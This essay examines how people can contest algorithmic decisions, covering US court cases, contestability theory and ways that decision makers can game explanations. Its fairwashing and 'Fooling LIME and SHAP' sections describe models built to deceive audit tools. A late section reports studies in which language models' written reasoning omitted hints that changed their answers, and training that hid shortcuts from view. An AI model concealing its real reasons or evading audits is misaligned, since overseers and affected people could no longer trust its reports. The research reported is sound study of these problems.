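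Public watchdogs can have similar problems because they often rely on the agency they are investigating for documents and explanations. The Royal Commission referred several matters, including the Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry, to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026).

Complaints can reduce this dependence because they give a regulator information that the organisation under investigation didn't select. A sudden rise in complaints about one kind of debt could also help an auditor decide which files to open first.

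## Can a decision be contested without an explanation?

To contest a decision, a person has to know enough to say what is wrong with it. American courts have had to decide how much a person needs to know when the decision comes from software. In those cases, people usually lacked more than an explanation.

### Scores that nobody in Houston could check

From 2011 the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In 2014 the local union sued on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017).

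The district had given teachers a fair amount of explanation. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) lists an overview of the idea behind the scores, a general description of the method, instructions for reading the report, and the names of the students linked to each teacher. But teachers had no way to check the calculation. SAS kept its code and equations secret even from the district, which never audited the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

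Teachers would also have needed other people's data to check their scores, because the system compared teachers with each other and one wrong score could affect the rest. The district said that correcting a single score would mean paying to run the whole analysis again, which might change every other teacher's report. The loan applicant in the earlier example could find the false missed payment in her own file, but a Houston teacher couldn't have told from her own file whether her score was right, even with a perfect copy of it.

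The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. They knew the laboratory's general methods and could cross-examine its director, but the samples no longer existed. An appeals court held that due process entitled them to test the samples themselves. The Houston court held that teachers were likewise entitled to test the accuracy of their scores, and it let their claim go forward. It didn't require SAS to reveal anything. It said that when secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secrets intact.

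The teachers also argued that the system was too vague to tell them what the district expected. The court rejected that argument because it thought the general information was enough for teachers to learn the rule, even though it was inadequate for disputing a result.

The two sides settled in 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended the use of such scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

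### What Idaho left out of its notices

Idaho's health department sets a yearly care budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who lives at home or in the community. An assessor visits and records the person's needs, and software uses that record to calculate the budget. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments.

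When the department cut budgets in 2011, it gave no reasons in the notices it sent. The benchmark budget had fallen from $54,965 to $24,476, according to Courthouse News Service. A complaint published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019) describes individual cuts of as much as 42%, by methods the department called "secrets".

People here lacked an explanation, among other things. In 2015 a federal appeals court found one of the notices inadequate because it did not specify why budgets had decreased, so people could not prepare a defence. The department's third attempt at a notice let an assessor tick a box to say that she had "verified" a change in someone's abilities. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, rejected that notice too, because if the assessor had relied on somebody else's comments, the person assessed would have no idea what to dispute.

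But a better notice would have solved only part of the problem. Assessors worked from a scoring booklet of about 20 pages and copied the totals onto worksheets by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at questions and answers from the booklet but could not copy them or use them at a hearing, because the publisher wanted to protect its copyright and keep the test confidential. Someone could therefore know that her score for dressing was wrong but be unable to show the hearing officer the page.

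Even a correct account of every addition and subtraction in one person's budget would not have revealed how badly the department had built the software. The department started with 3,512 records, discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and eventually used 733. One record gave a participant's budget as $24 million. A programme manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the software gave them, but the department had never counted how many did. The plaintiffs' lawyers learned all this by questioning the department's staff under oath.

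Before the department abolished an earlier reconsideration step, human reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. The remaining hearing officers had no authority to change a budget.

Winmill gave the department 90 days to produce four plans: to let people use the relevant parts of the booklet in appeals, to find each of them a competent representative, to define the "health and safety" standard for raising a budget, and to repair and regularly test the software. He also gave preliminary approval to a settlement that let people inspect and copy the budget-setting methods and data. But according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to introduce a fair new system, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

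### A rule without public notice, and a score that was only one factor

Arkansas used to have nurses decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. In 2016 it began using a formula instead. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, federal officials had approved a new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. Seven recipients sued, alleging that the change had cut hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts and held that the recipients did not have to go through the agency's own appeals first.

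In May 2018 a judge barred the formula until the state adopted proper rules for it. The state had not given adequate public notice before applying it to about 8,000 people, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The recipients didn't need an explanation of anyone's hours, or access to data or code, to prove that the public had lacked a chance to object before the rule took effect. The ruling did not bring back the nurses' judgement, however. A federal official told the state that it could not use "nurse discretion" to allocate hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

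In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant unsuccessfully challenged a Wisconsin court's use of a proprietary computerised risk assessment at sentencing. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas cites the case for the holding that this use did not violate due process, because the assessment was a "non-determinative factor" in the sentence. The dispute was again about a secret method, but the defendant did not win an order to disclose it.

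Houston's school district similarly argued that a hearing officer was free to ignore a teacher's score. The court did not find this credible, given the district's policy of removing teachers with low scores. If access depends on how much a score influences a decision, people also need evidence of how officials use the score, which no explanation of the model provides.

### Four ways a refusal can be wrong

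Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence would show that a decision should change, whereas the courts were deciding what a fair procedure requires. They judge a decision by the decision maker's own principles because most disputes end in negotiation, where a bank should find it hard to defend a refusal that breaks its own rule.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't see the future, so it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Write x for an applicant's true features and p(x) for the share of people with those features who repay. By the bank's own rule, the correct decision is to approve if p(x) > 0.8. But the bank has only a model's estimate of p, and the features in its file may be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of error, listed here from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

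| Level | What is wrong | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision gets the underlying fact wrong | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision gets wrong what her true features warrant | More than 80% of people with her true features repay |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone with similar features | It should have treated a similar applicant differently |
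| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone similar | It gives a similar applicant 85% when the truth is 95% |

A decision can be wrong at one of the first two levels and not the other. A woman with a 75% chance of repaying would probably have repaid, but the bank followed its rule when it refused her, and it accepted such mistakes when it chose the cut-off. At the bottom two levels, the error may concern only other people.

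### What an explanation can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues examine three popular kinds of explanation: counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for invented people similar to the applicant, and reports the weights. Anchors looks for a few conditions that are nearly always enough to determine the model's decision for similar people.

An explanation can expose a mistake by clashing with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit data and found that it refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more should help, but that doesn't show which answer is wrong. The model may have needed to approve both requests or refuse both.

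The proof uses an artificial model with one feature, x, which ranges from 0 to 1 and equals a person's true chance of repaying. The bank should approve people whose x is at least 0.5, but the faulty model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75.

- The model refuses someone at 0.20, and a counterfactual shows that it would approve her at 0.26. Two people so alike should get the same answer, so there is an error. But she has only a 20% chance of repaying, so her refusal is correct, and the mistake is the approval at 0.26.
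- It approves someone at 0.60. LIME shows that a higher x would lower her score, although it should raise it. The model's estimates near her are wrong, but it makes the right decision for everyone within 0.1 of her.
- It approves someone at 0.55. Anchors reports that being between 0.25 and 0.75 is enough for approval, which conflicts with the sound rule that people below 0.5 should be refused. The model is wrong about someone at 0.49 and right about her.

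In each case the common-sense rule is correct, but real rules of thumb often have exceptions. For instance, a lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently for legal reasons, and an applicant with a very high income may have unstable self-employment.

This result is about proof, and explanations still have some use. An error close to the applicant might be enough to trigger a review even if it can't overturn the decision, a distinction that Huang and Grote draw. People can also compare an explanation with what they know about their own lives, which is firmer than a rule of thumb. A counterfactual that mentioned the missed payment would help the loan applicant find the error, but she would need her payment records to prove it.

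### Wrong facts and missing facts

The most straightforward ground for reversing a decision is that the model used wrong feature values. If a person can prove her true features, and the model would decide differently on them, the decision is epistemically contestable. This argument assumes that the model decides correctly when its inputs are correct. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that a bank would find this assumption hard to deny, because denying it would mean questioning the model it relies on.

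Both halves of the condition matter. The loan applicant scores 15 with the false missed payment and 30 without it, which is above the cut-off of 20. If she earned €20,000 instead of €30,000, correcting the file would raise her score only from −5 to 10. The bank should still correct the record, but under its own rule she would not get the loan. To know which situation she is in, she needs to see her file and find out how the model scores the corrected version.

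Overruling evidence concerns facts that the model never considered. A student flagged by software for cheating might produce early drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. She accepts that her exam answers looked suspicious but argues that the school should consider other evidence too. Such evidence is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision is normatively wrong. Some wrong refusals cannot be proved wrong, such as denying a loan to a borrower who would repay it only because she later wins the lottery.

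Freiesleben and colleagues argue that using more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if predictions are as good as the evidence allows. This strictly holds only for a cut-off of 50%. A bank with a cut-off of 80% treats a bad loan as worse than a wrongful refusal, so for that bank the claim holds only if the two mistakes are weighted as its cut-off implies. A greater difficulty in practice is that the bank has no model that turns a new job offer or a letter from an employer into a probability, so the applicant has to persuade a person that such evidence matters.

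### When equally good models disagree

The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give the same person different results. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, so a bank that repeated its procedure would get a somewhat different model each time.

Suppose it does so 50 times and gets 50 models that perform about equally well. The bank's chosen model refuses an applicant, but 18 of the 50 would approve her. Only one answer is correct given her features and the bank's cut-off:

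- If she should be approved, the 32 models that refuse her are wrong, which is 64% of them.
- If she should be refused, the 18 models that approve her are wrong, which is 36% of them.

Whichever it is, a model picked at random misjudges her with a probability of at least

min(18/50, 32/50) = 0.36.

The theorem's probability describes the process of picking a model before anyone knows which one the bank will get, so it doesn't establish that this particular refusal has at least a 36% chance of being wrong. If she should be refused, this refusal is correct, however many other models would have approved her. A figure for the refusal itself requires a further assumption. For example, if the chance that she should be approved equals the share of models that would approve her, then the chance that the refusal is wrong is 36%.

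The bound also doesn't show which way most models decided. It would still be 0.36 if 32 models approved her and 18 refused, although she would then have a much better case. An applicant should therefore ask for the split as well as the bound. With only 50 models, the 36% also has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

The theorem requires that the applicant's features are recorded correctly and that the bank's model is a random draw from the same process as the others. The result counts against the bank only if the bank also has no good reason to think its own model is better. A bank might have such a reason if it tested its model on people like the applicant and found it more accurate than the alternatives. If it kept the first model that performed well enough, it has no such reason. Choosing a model because it is fairer overall or easier to read can be sensible, but it isn't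 evidence that the model is right about her.

A bank could also hide disagreement by comparing its model only with near copies. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the comparison models at random from all the plausible, high-performing ones, without regard to who is complaining. They acknowledge that training so many models, each of which must also meet fairness standards, could be expensive.

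Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the grounds that can justify reversal. With 18 approvals out of 50, though, most of the evidence still favours refusal, and a human review seems more reasonable than an automatic loan. The reason for the split also matters. If all 50 estimates are close to the cut-off, she is a borderline case, and the bank has to set the cut-off somewhere. If some are far above it and others far below, the models provide little reliable information about people like her, and the bank should be more willing to consider evidence from outside the file.

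### Where a counterfactual is the evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues set aside complaints about discrimination, where an explanation can be much more useful. Suppose a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white and everything else about him had stayed the same. Huang and Grote argue that this alone can be enough to demand that the employer revoke the decision. He can object to the part his race played even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have got him the interview.

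Knowing which counterfactuals to check is difficult. A model might reject a Black woman even if she were white, and even if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing one characteristic at a time would miss this. With three yes-or-no characteristics, there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Counterfactuals can also show that a generally reliable pattern doesn't fit a particular person. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the model would not predict this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave him with too much iron. His diagnosis is overruling evidence, and he can see why it is relevant because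 the counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet. He still needs to know a good deal of medicine to make the connection.

Huang and Grote think asking people directly whether their records are correct is an easier and better way to find errors in the data than using counterfactuals, which reveal such errors only by chance.

### Letting people ask their own questions

A person with a particular suspicion could test it if the decision maker let her choose what to ask the model. Freiesleben and colleagues call this what-if access, where she can enter a limited number of alternative facts and see what the model predicts. Huang and Grote similarly propose letting the person choose several counterfactual queries. The loan applicant would need only one query, with the missed payment removed.

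Both proposals limit the number of queries, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. The applicant could learn all three weights in the bank's simple formula from three queries. She knows she scored 15. Adding €1,000 of income raises the score to 17, adding €1,000 of debt lowers it to 12, and removing the missed payment raises it to 30. A model with hundreds of features would be harder to copy, and a bank could protect itself further by answering only yes or no. But the tighter the limits, the more likely she is to run out of queries before she finds the fault.

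A person contesting a decision also has to think of the right question. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with headaches who knows all her own habits but not which one is the cause. They suggest publishing the features that matter most on average and providing case workers who know the model and have seen earlier disputes. Case workers cost money, and people who learn how a model decides may use that knowledge to game it, which is easier for people who are already well off. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

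### Whether understanding has to come first

Many of the experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed would say that explanation still comes first. One said that "contesting presupposes understanding", and the European court took a similar view in the Dun & Bradstreet case. They are right that people can't dispute a decision they know nothing about.

What a person must understand to contest a decision depends on what went wrong. In Houston, teachers had to understand a calculation that used other teachers' data, while in Arkansas, people had to understand how the state had adopted a rule. Idaho's participants needed reasons for the cuts, as well as the scoring booklet, the records behind the software and someone to help them. The loan applicant could win with a copy of her file and proof that the missed payment belonged to someone else, even if the bank never explained her score.

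Some of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the European right to an explanation could include what-if access and information about predictive multiplicity. If an explanation is any information that helps a person understand a decision, nearly every challenge needs one, but a bank could no longer meet its duty to explain with a letter listing its main reasons. If an explanation is an account of why the decision came out as it did, it is one kind of information among several. Someone who suspects that her race counted against her needs that account, but someone whose record is wrong would find the file itself much more useful.

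## How explanations can be used to avoid giving a remedy

When a bank explains a refusal to a customer, the customer may use the explanation against it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this an adversarial context. In a cooperative context, such as a company working with doctors on a tool for detecting skin cancer, everyone wants the most informative explanation. A bank that expects a complaint is better off giving an explanation that leaves the customer no grounds for one, and it may be able to do so without lying.

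### Choosing which true explanation to give

The bank would have approved the loan applicant if she had earned €2,500 more, or if her file hadn't wrongly listed a missed payment. A letter that mentions only her income is accurate, but it gives her no reason to look for the error.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, try to define when a lender's choice of explanation is dishonest. They assume the lender has a procedure for generating counterfactual explanations and a rule for ranking them, such as preferring those that change the fewest features. The lender cherry-picks if it gives someone anything other than the top-ranked explanation. In their example, Bob, the lender, claims to prefer the fewest changes. His model would have accepted Alice if she had been a man, which is one change, but he tells her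 to earn €10,000 more and work for two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and is accepted, and never learns that her gender had counted against her.

By this definition, the bank in the loan example might not be cherry-picking. The applicant's three counterfactuals tie because each changes one feature, and the bank could have a rule that puts income first in a tie.

A lender can also choose how to rank the possible explanations after seeing them. Hinns and colleagues describe a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. If the lender ranks explanations by the number of changes, the best one is that she would need to earn €28,000 and be a man. If it ranks them by a common measure of distance, the best one is that she would need to earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be a year older. Its distance is 1.025, against 1.044 for the first explanation.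 Both rules are defensible, so the lender can announce the second and appear to have used it from the start.

Auditors would struggle to catch this. In a test on census data, the researchers acted as a provider that claimed to rank explanations by how few changes they required, but withheld every explanation involving sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor with the provider's code who checked the first 10 people would have found nothing wrong. Checking the first 100 would have revealed 8 people whose explanations were worse than the stated rule allowed. An auditor without the random seeds would struggle more, because the search gives different answers each time it runs. In 25 of 100 comparisons between censored and uncensored runs, the censored explanations changed fewer features on average.

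### A justification for either answer

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how often a decision maker could find a respectable justification for whatever it had decided. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS, a commercial tool, had rated for risk of reoffending.

A justification had to be simple and checkable against past records. It could mention at most two features, and never race, age or sex. For example, a justification could be that people with a certain charge and two earlier juvenile convictions were significantly less likely to reoffend than arrested people in general. Zhou and Joachims searched every combination of features and kept all the statements that passed a statistical test. With so many combinations, some will pass by chance, but a defendant who receives only one statement can't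 know how many others the decision maker tried.

They then took 1,235 cases that they had kept out of the search. In 846 of them, or 68%, they had one justification for rating the person high-risk and another for rating the same person low-risk. They also checked how many decisions they could defend under four different ways of deciding:

| How the system rates people | Decisions with a usable justification |
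|---|---|
| The commercial tool's real ratings | 91.5% |
| By race | 88.2% |
| With perfect knowledge of who reoffends | 91.7% |
| At random | 83.2% |

A defendant whom the system had rated by race would therefore usually get a true justification that had nothing to do with the rating. These justifications describe past defendants rather than the model, so they aren't strictly explanations, but the defendant may not see the difference.

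Zhou and Joachims found contradictions when they looked at all the cases together. In a version that allowed three features, on average only 67% of the people who fitted a justification given under the commercial tool had received the same rating as the person it was given to. For the racist system, the figure was 62%. Any simple rule will have exceptions, so an auditor couldn't say which of these numbers was suspicious.

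Outsiders did better by ignoring the official justifications and testing their own. When Zhou and Joachims allowed race as a feature, the figure for the racist system rose to 92%, while the commercial tool's rose only to 69%. This test requires the case data and the decisions, but no explanation from the decision maker.

### Methods that disagree

Even a lender that wants to give the main reason for a refusal may find several. SHAP, a popular method, compares the applicant with a reference group and divides the difference between her score and the group's average score among her features. For a formula like the bank's, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between her value and the group's average value for that feature.

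Suppose the bank's customers on average earn €40,000, owe €10,000 and have missed 0.2 payments. Customers with incomes close to the applicant's have the same averages, except that they earn €30,000.

| Feature | Compared with all customers | Compared with customers on similar incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 | 2 × (30 − 30) = 0 |
| Debt | −3 × (10 − 10) = 0 | −3 × (10 − 10) = 0 |
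| Missed payments | −15 × (1 − 0.2) = −12 | −15 × (1 − 0.2) = −12 |

Both columns are correct. The bank can use the first to tell her that her income was the main problem, although the second would have led her directly to the false record.

A bank that uses a more complicated model has more explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to the same model's prediction about the same person. One gave a large role to the first of 12 features, and another ranked the ninth highest. On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. They argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can prove that the bank chose the wrong method. "The main reason" is therefore often vaguer than a refusal letter suggests, though this doesn't excuse every choice of explanation, since the applicant's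 15-point deduction is a fact about the formula.

Engineers can tolerate disagreement between explanation methods because they can run both methods and compare the results, which the applicant can't do with a single letter. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), data scientists said they looked at the top 5 to 10 features and considered two methods to disagree if they listed different ones. *XALIGN* (2026) presents such disagreements as a source of insight into how a model behaves.

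### Making an unfair model look fair

A company can also explain its decisions with a model it didn't use. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a company that faces complaints about an unfair model. It looks for a short list of if-then rules that gives mostly the same answers but treats people more equally, and then presents those rules as its explanation. Their program searches for rules that minimise

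(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

- Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the real model give different answers.
- Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get the good result.
- β sets how much the company cares about looking fair.
- λ penalises long lists, which are harder to read.

One test of this used a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The share of people predicted to earn that much differed by 13 percentage points between the men and women whose complaint the imaginary company was answering. The best set of rules for explaining the model agreed with it for 91% of people but had a gap of just under 6 points. By one measure, gender was the second most important feature in the real model and the least important in the rules.

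Finding rules for one person was even easier, because the rules had to match the model only for that person. With β at 0.9, the researchers found rules for each of 2,634 women the model had rejected. Each set of rules gave the woman the same result as the model and treated men and women with similar records equally.

Complaints from new people probably wouldn't expose the company, even though it tailored its rules to the first group. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested this on four datasets, using explanations with less than half the unfairness of the real models. The explanations still agreed with those models for more than 81% of people on the hardest dataset and 96% on the easiest. They did about as well on people outside the original group, and on models other than the one they were built to explain. The paper suggests that auditors instead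 measure how much fairness varies among all the simple models that closely match the real one. If it varies widely, the company had plenty of room to choose an explanation that looked fairer than the real model.

### Fooling the explanation tools

An auditor could refuse the company's explanation and run LIME or SHAP herself. Both tools rely on the model's answers about invented people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the invented people look odd. LIME, for instance, adds random noise to a person's features, which produces combinations that rarely occur in real records. A company can exploit this with a model of the form

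e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real person, and ψ(x) otherwise

- f is the discriminatory rule. In one test it labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everybody else low-risk.
- ψ (psi) is a harmless rule that uses an unrelated feature.
- A separate classifier, trained on real records and altered copies of them, decides which rule to apply.

The model applies the discriminatory rule to real people but mostly applies the harmless one to the tools' queries. Slack and colleagues tested this on data about defendants, communities and credit applicants. They report that neither tool flagged race or gender as important for any of the people they tested, although race or gender alone determined the real decisions.

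Researchers have manipulated counterfactual searches too. They trained models for which the recommended changes seemed about equally demanding for two groups, but a tiny alteration to a person's file made the search recommend much easier changes. A lender could make that alteration for only the customers it favoured.

Such tricks could undermine services that let people put their own questions to a model. If the applicant asks what her score would be without the missed payment, she is also asking about an invented person, so a dishonest bank could answer using a different model. A what-if service therefore needs some check that the bank is using the same model to answer her as it used to refuse her.

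An auditor who compared the results for real Black and white defendants would still see discrimination this crude at once, without needing any explanation. Bordt and colleagues add that someone reading the code could in principle find certain attacks of this kind, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for the tools themselves. But according to Hinns and colleagues, the detection methods proposed so far can't eliminate fairwashing in general.

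### Why one answer cannot expose a lie

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that a person who sees only the decision about her and its explanation can't tell whether the explanation is honest. It compares the decision maker to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes.

Suppose a bank secretly refuses everyone from one district. It could deceive a customer there as follows:

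1. It applies the secret rule and refuses her.
2. It looks for an innocent rule that would also refuse her. She owes €10,000, so "refuse anyone who owes more than €9,000" will do.
3. It tells her that her debt was too high.

The applicant can check that she owes more than €9,000 and that the bank refused her, and both facts fit the innocent rule. That rule only has to give the same result as the secret one in her case, so the bank can always find one. At the extreme, the rule could refuse only her, but Le Merrer and Trédan also show how to produce more believable ones.

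To expose the lie, she would need to find somebody who owes more than €9,000 and got a loan. Campaigners test real nightclubs by sending people who differ only in the suspected feature, and borrowers could try something similar. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) points out that people may also uncover the deception by comparing the explanations they received. But Le Merrer and Trédan found that a customer who collects several explanations is unlikely to spot a contradiction in practice. They call for cryptographic proofs or for groups of customers to pool what they see.

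Kroll and colleagues' commitments, which tie a company to one formula in advance, could help if the bank also had to prove that its explanation came from that formula. The bank then couldn't invent a new rule for each complaint, though it could still choose which part of the formula to mention.

### An explanation in place of a review

A lender can avoid giving a remedy without deceiving anyone if customers treat an explanation as the end of the matter. In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) fears that the European right to an explanation is heading this way. He criticises the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment for excluding mathematical formulas as too technical for ordinary people. He thinks this leaves companies to generate and select the explanations, although they have an interest in avoiding accountability. The result could be a "procedural sedative" that calms people without helping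 them to contest anything.

He adds that the GDPR gives people "not a right to an accurate explanation". This goes too far, since the court required an account of the procedure "actually applied", which rules out an invented one. His point about checking is better, because a customer without the formula or the technical details has to take the company's word for what it applied, unless a court appoints an expert, as the one in Vienna did. The Houston teachers similarly couldn't check a score using the general information they received.

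In *Algorithmic Explainability*, Babic and Cohen (2023) make a related complaint about "explainable" AI, which they call a "bait and switch" because people who ask to understand a complex model get a post-hoc explanation instead. They also call this "fool's gold", and would rather openly weigh the accuracy that might be lost by using a model people can read. The studies Buijsman cites suggest that the loss may be small.

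The sedative argument assumes that explanations calm people, which experiments would need to test. Metikoš cites research showing that people can value a procedure even when it doesn't affect the outcome. He accepts that the resulting trust has some worth, but warns that it also leaves people open to manipulation.

### Advice that moves the problem to the applicant

Advice on how to qualify next time shifts the work from the bank to the applicant. If the bank tells her to repay €1,670 of debt and she doesn't, it can point out that it told her how to get the loan. If she repays it, she gets the loan and the bank never has to explain where the missed payment came from.

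Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) that the demand for feasible advice can corrupt explanations, which they think should aim at understanding instead. Some researchers who design such advice agree that it has limits. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) notes that the advice must meet conditions unrelated to the model, such as being practical for the person, and concludes that it isn't suitable for contesting or auditing a decision.

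A dishonest lender can also use those conditions as a good excuse. In Hinns and colleagues' test, the provider hid discrimination by leaving out explanations that involved sex or marital status. A well-designed recourse tool leaves out many of the same explanations, because it makes no sense to advise applicants to change their sex. If a lender's explanations never mention sex, an auditor can't tell from this alone whether the lender is giving useful advice or hiding discrimination.

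The two uses need separate documents. A lender could send advice that covers only what people can change, and a separate record of every feature that affected the decision. If the lender sends only the advice, the applicant cannot tell what the tool omitted.

### Delay through secrecy

A company that claims a trade secret can postpone an explanation without refusing one. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, a data protection authority or a court has to rule on the claim. Metikoš warns that these bodies are already overwhelmed, so the procedure gives companies an easy way to "delay, delay, delay".

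Delay can matter more than the eventual ruling. The applicant may need the loan for a house that someone else will buy next month. An explanation two years later may help her correct her file, but it won't get her that house. The bank loses little by waiting. Even a sincere secrecy claim can cause this delay, since a credit agency may have competitors who would like to copy its formula.

### When a language model writes the reasons

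A bank could also have a language model assess an application and write the refusal letter. The letter would probably be clear and polite, but it is also generated by the model and may leave out the actual reason for the refusal. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a fluent rationale may make people more willing to accept a recommendation, even though it doesn't identify what the recommendation was based on.

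Chen, Benton and colleagues measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

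Other tests have found much lower rates of unfaithful reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini consistently gave contradictory answers, each supported by a plausible argument, in 13% of cases, compared with only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

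The same Claude model therefore looks very unreliable in one study and almost perfect in the other. The first study planted an influence and counted how often the model failed to mention it. The second could detect a problem only if it led to contradictory answers. A refused applicant's situation is closer to the first study's, because she wants to know whether something in her file affected the result, and a biased model could treat her consistently. Both studies used models that are now old, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems.

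Training can also make stated reasons less informative. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty reduced the shortcuts a model openly discussed, while unmentioned shortcuts became more common. An agency that trained a system to write letters that survive appeals might unintentionally get a similar result.

One way to avoid the problem is to have something other than the language model make the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A logic solver determines whether a patient is eligible and records each step, the assumptions it used and the conditions that would reverse the result. Someone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and run the process again.

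This suits written rules, such as the entry criteria for a trial or a welfare benefit. It suits lending less well, because a bank is estimating whether someone will repay. The recorded steps show which facts in the patient's file the result depended on, but they can't show that those facts are true.

### Administrative law's answer to invented reasons

American courts faced the problem of after-the-fact reasons long before AI. In the 1940s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The SEC thought earlier court decisions required this. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that they didn't, and it refused to uphold the order on the better grounds the SEC's lawyers offered in court. Judges must assess an agency's decision by the reasons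 it relied on at the time.

A post-hoc explanation resembles those lawyers' arguments because it also accounts for a result after the fact. Under the *Chenery* rule, a benefits agency presumably couldn't justify an unlawful cut by running LIME after the recipient sued and giving the output as its reason. The agency would need a record of its grounds from the time of the decision.

The rule doesn't guarantee a different outcome. The SEC reconsidered the managers' case, reached the same result for new reasons and won when the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1947. The managers gained a fresh decision that the SEC had to defend on its actual grounds.

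Courts can also reject a reason that an agency gave at the time if it turns out to be a pretext. In 2018 the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the next census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But internal documents and testimony showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found the stated reason "contrived" and sent the matter back. The government then dropped the question.

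The challengers won because they could compare the official explanation with evidence that Ross hadn't chosen to give them. For an automated decision, that evidence would include the model version, the data it received and the record of its calculation. Someone who has only the explanation is in the position the challengers would have been in without the emails.

Such cases are rare, however. Judges normally consider only the record an agency supplies, and the Court said in the census case that an agency may have unstated reasons as well as a valid stated one. Both rules apply only to government agencies, so the loan applicant couldn't use them against her bank. American lending law comes closer by requiring refusal notices to give the reasons a lender actually used.

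### What companies are known to have done

Researchers built the deceptive models in the fairwashing and LIME experiments, so the experiments show that a company could hide discrimination this way but not that any company has. The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, because Le Merrer and Trédan's proof implies that individual customers wouldn't notice.

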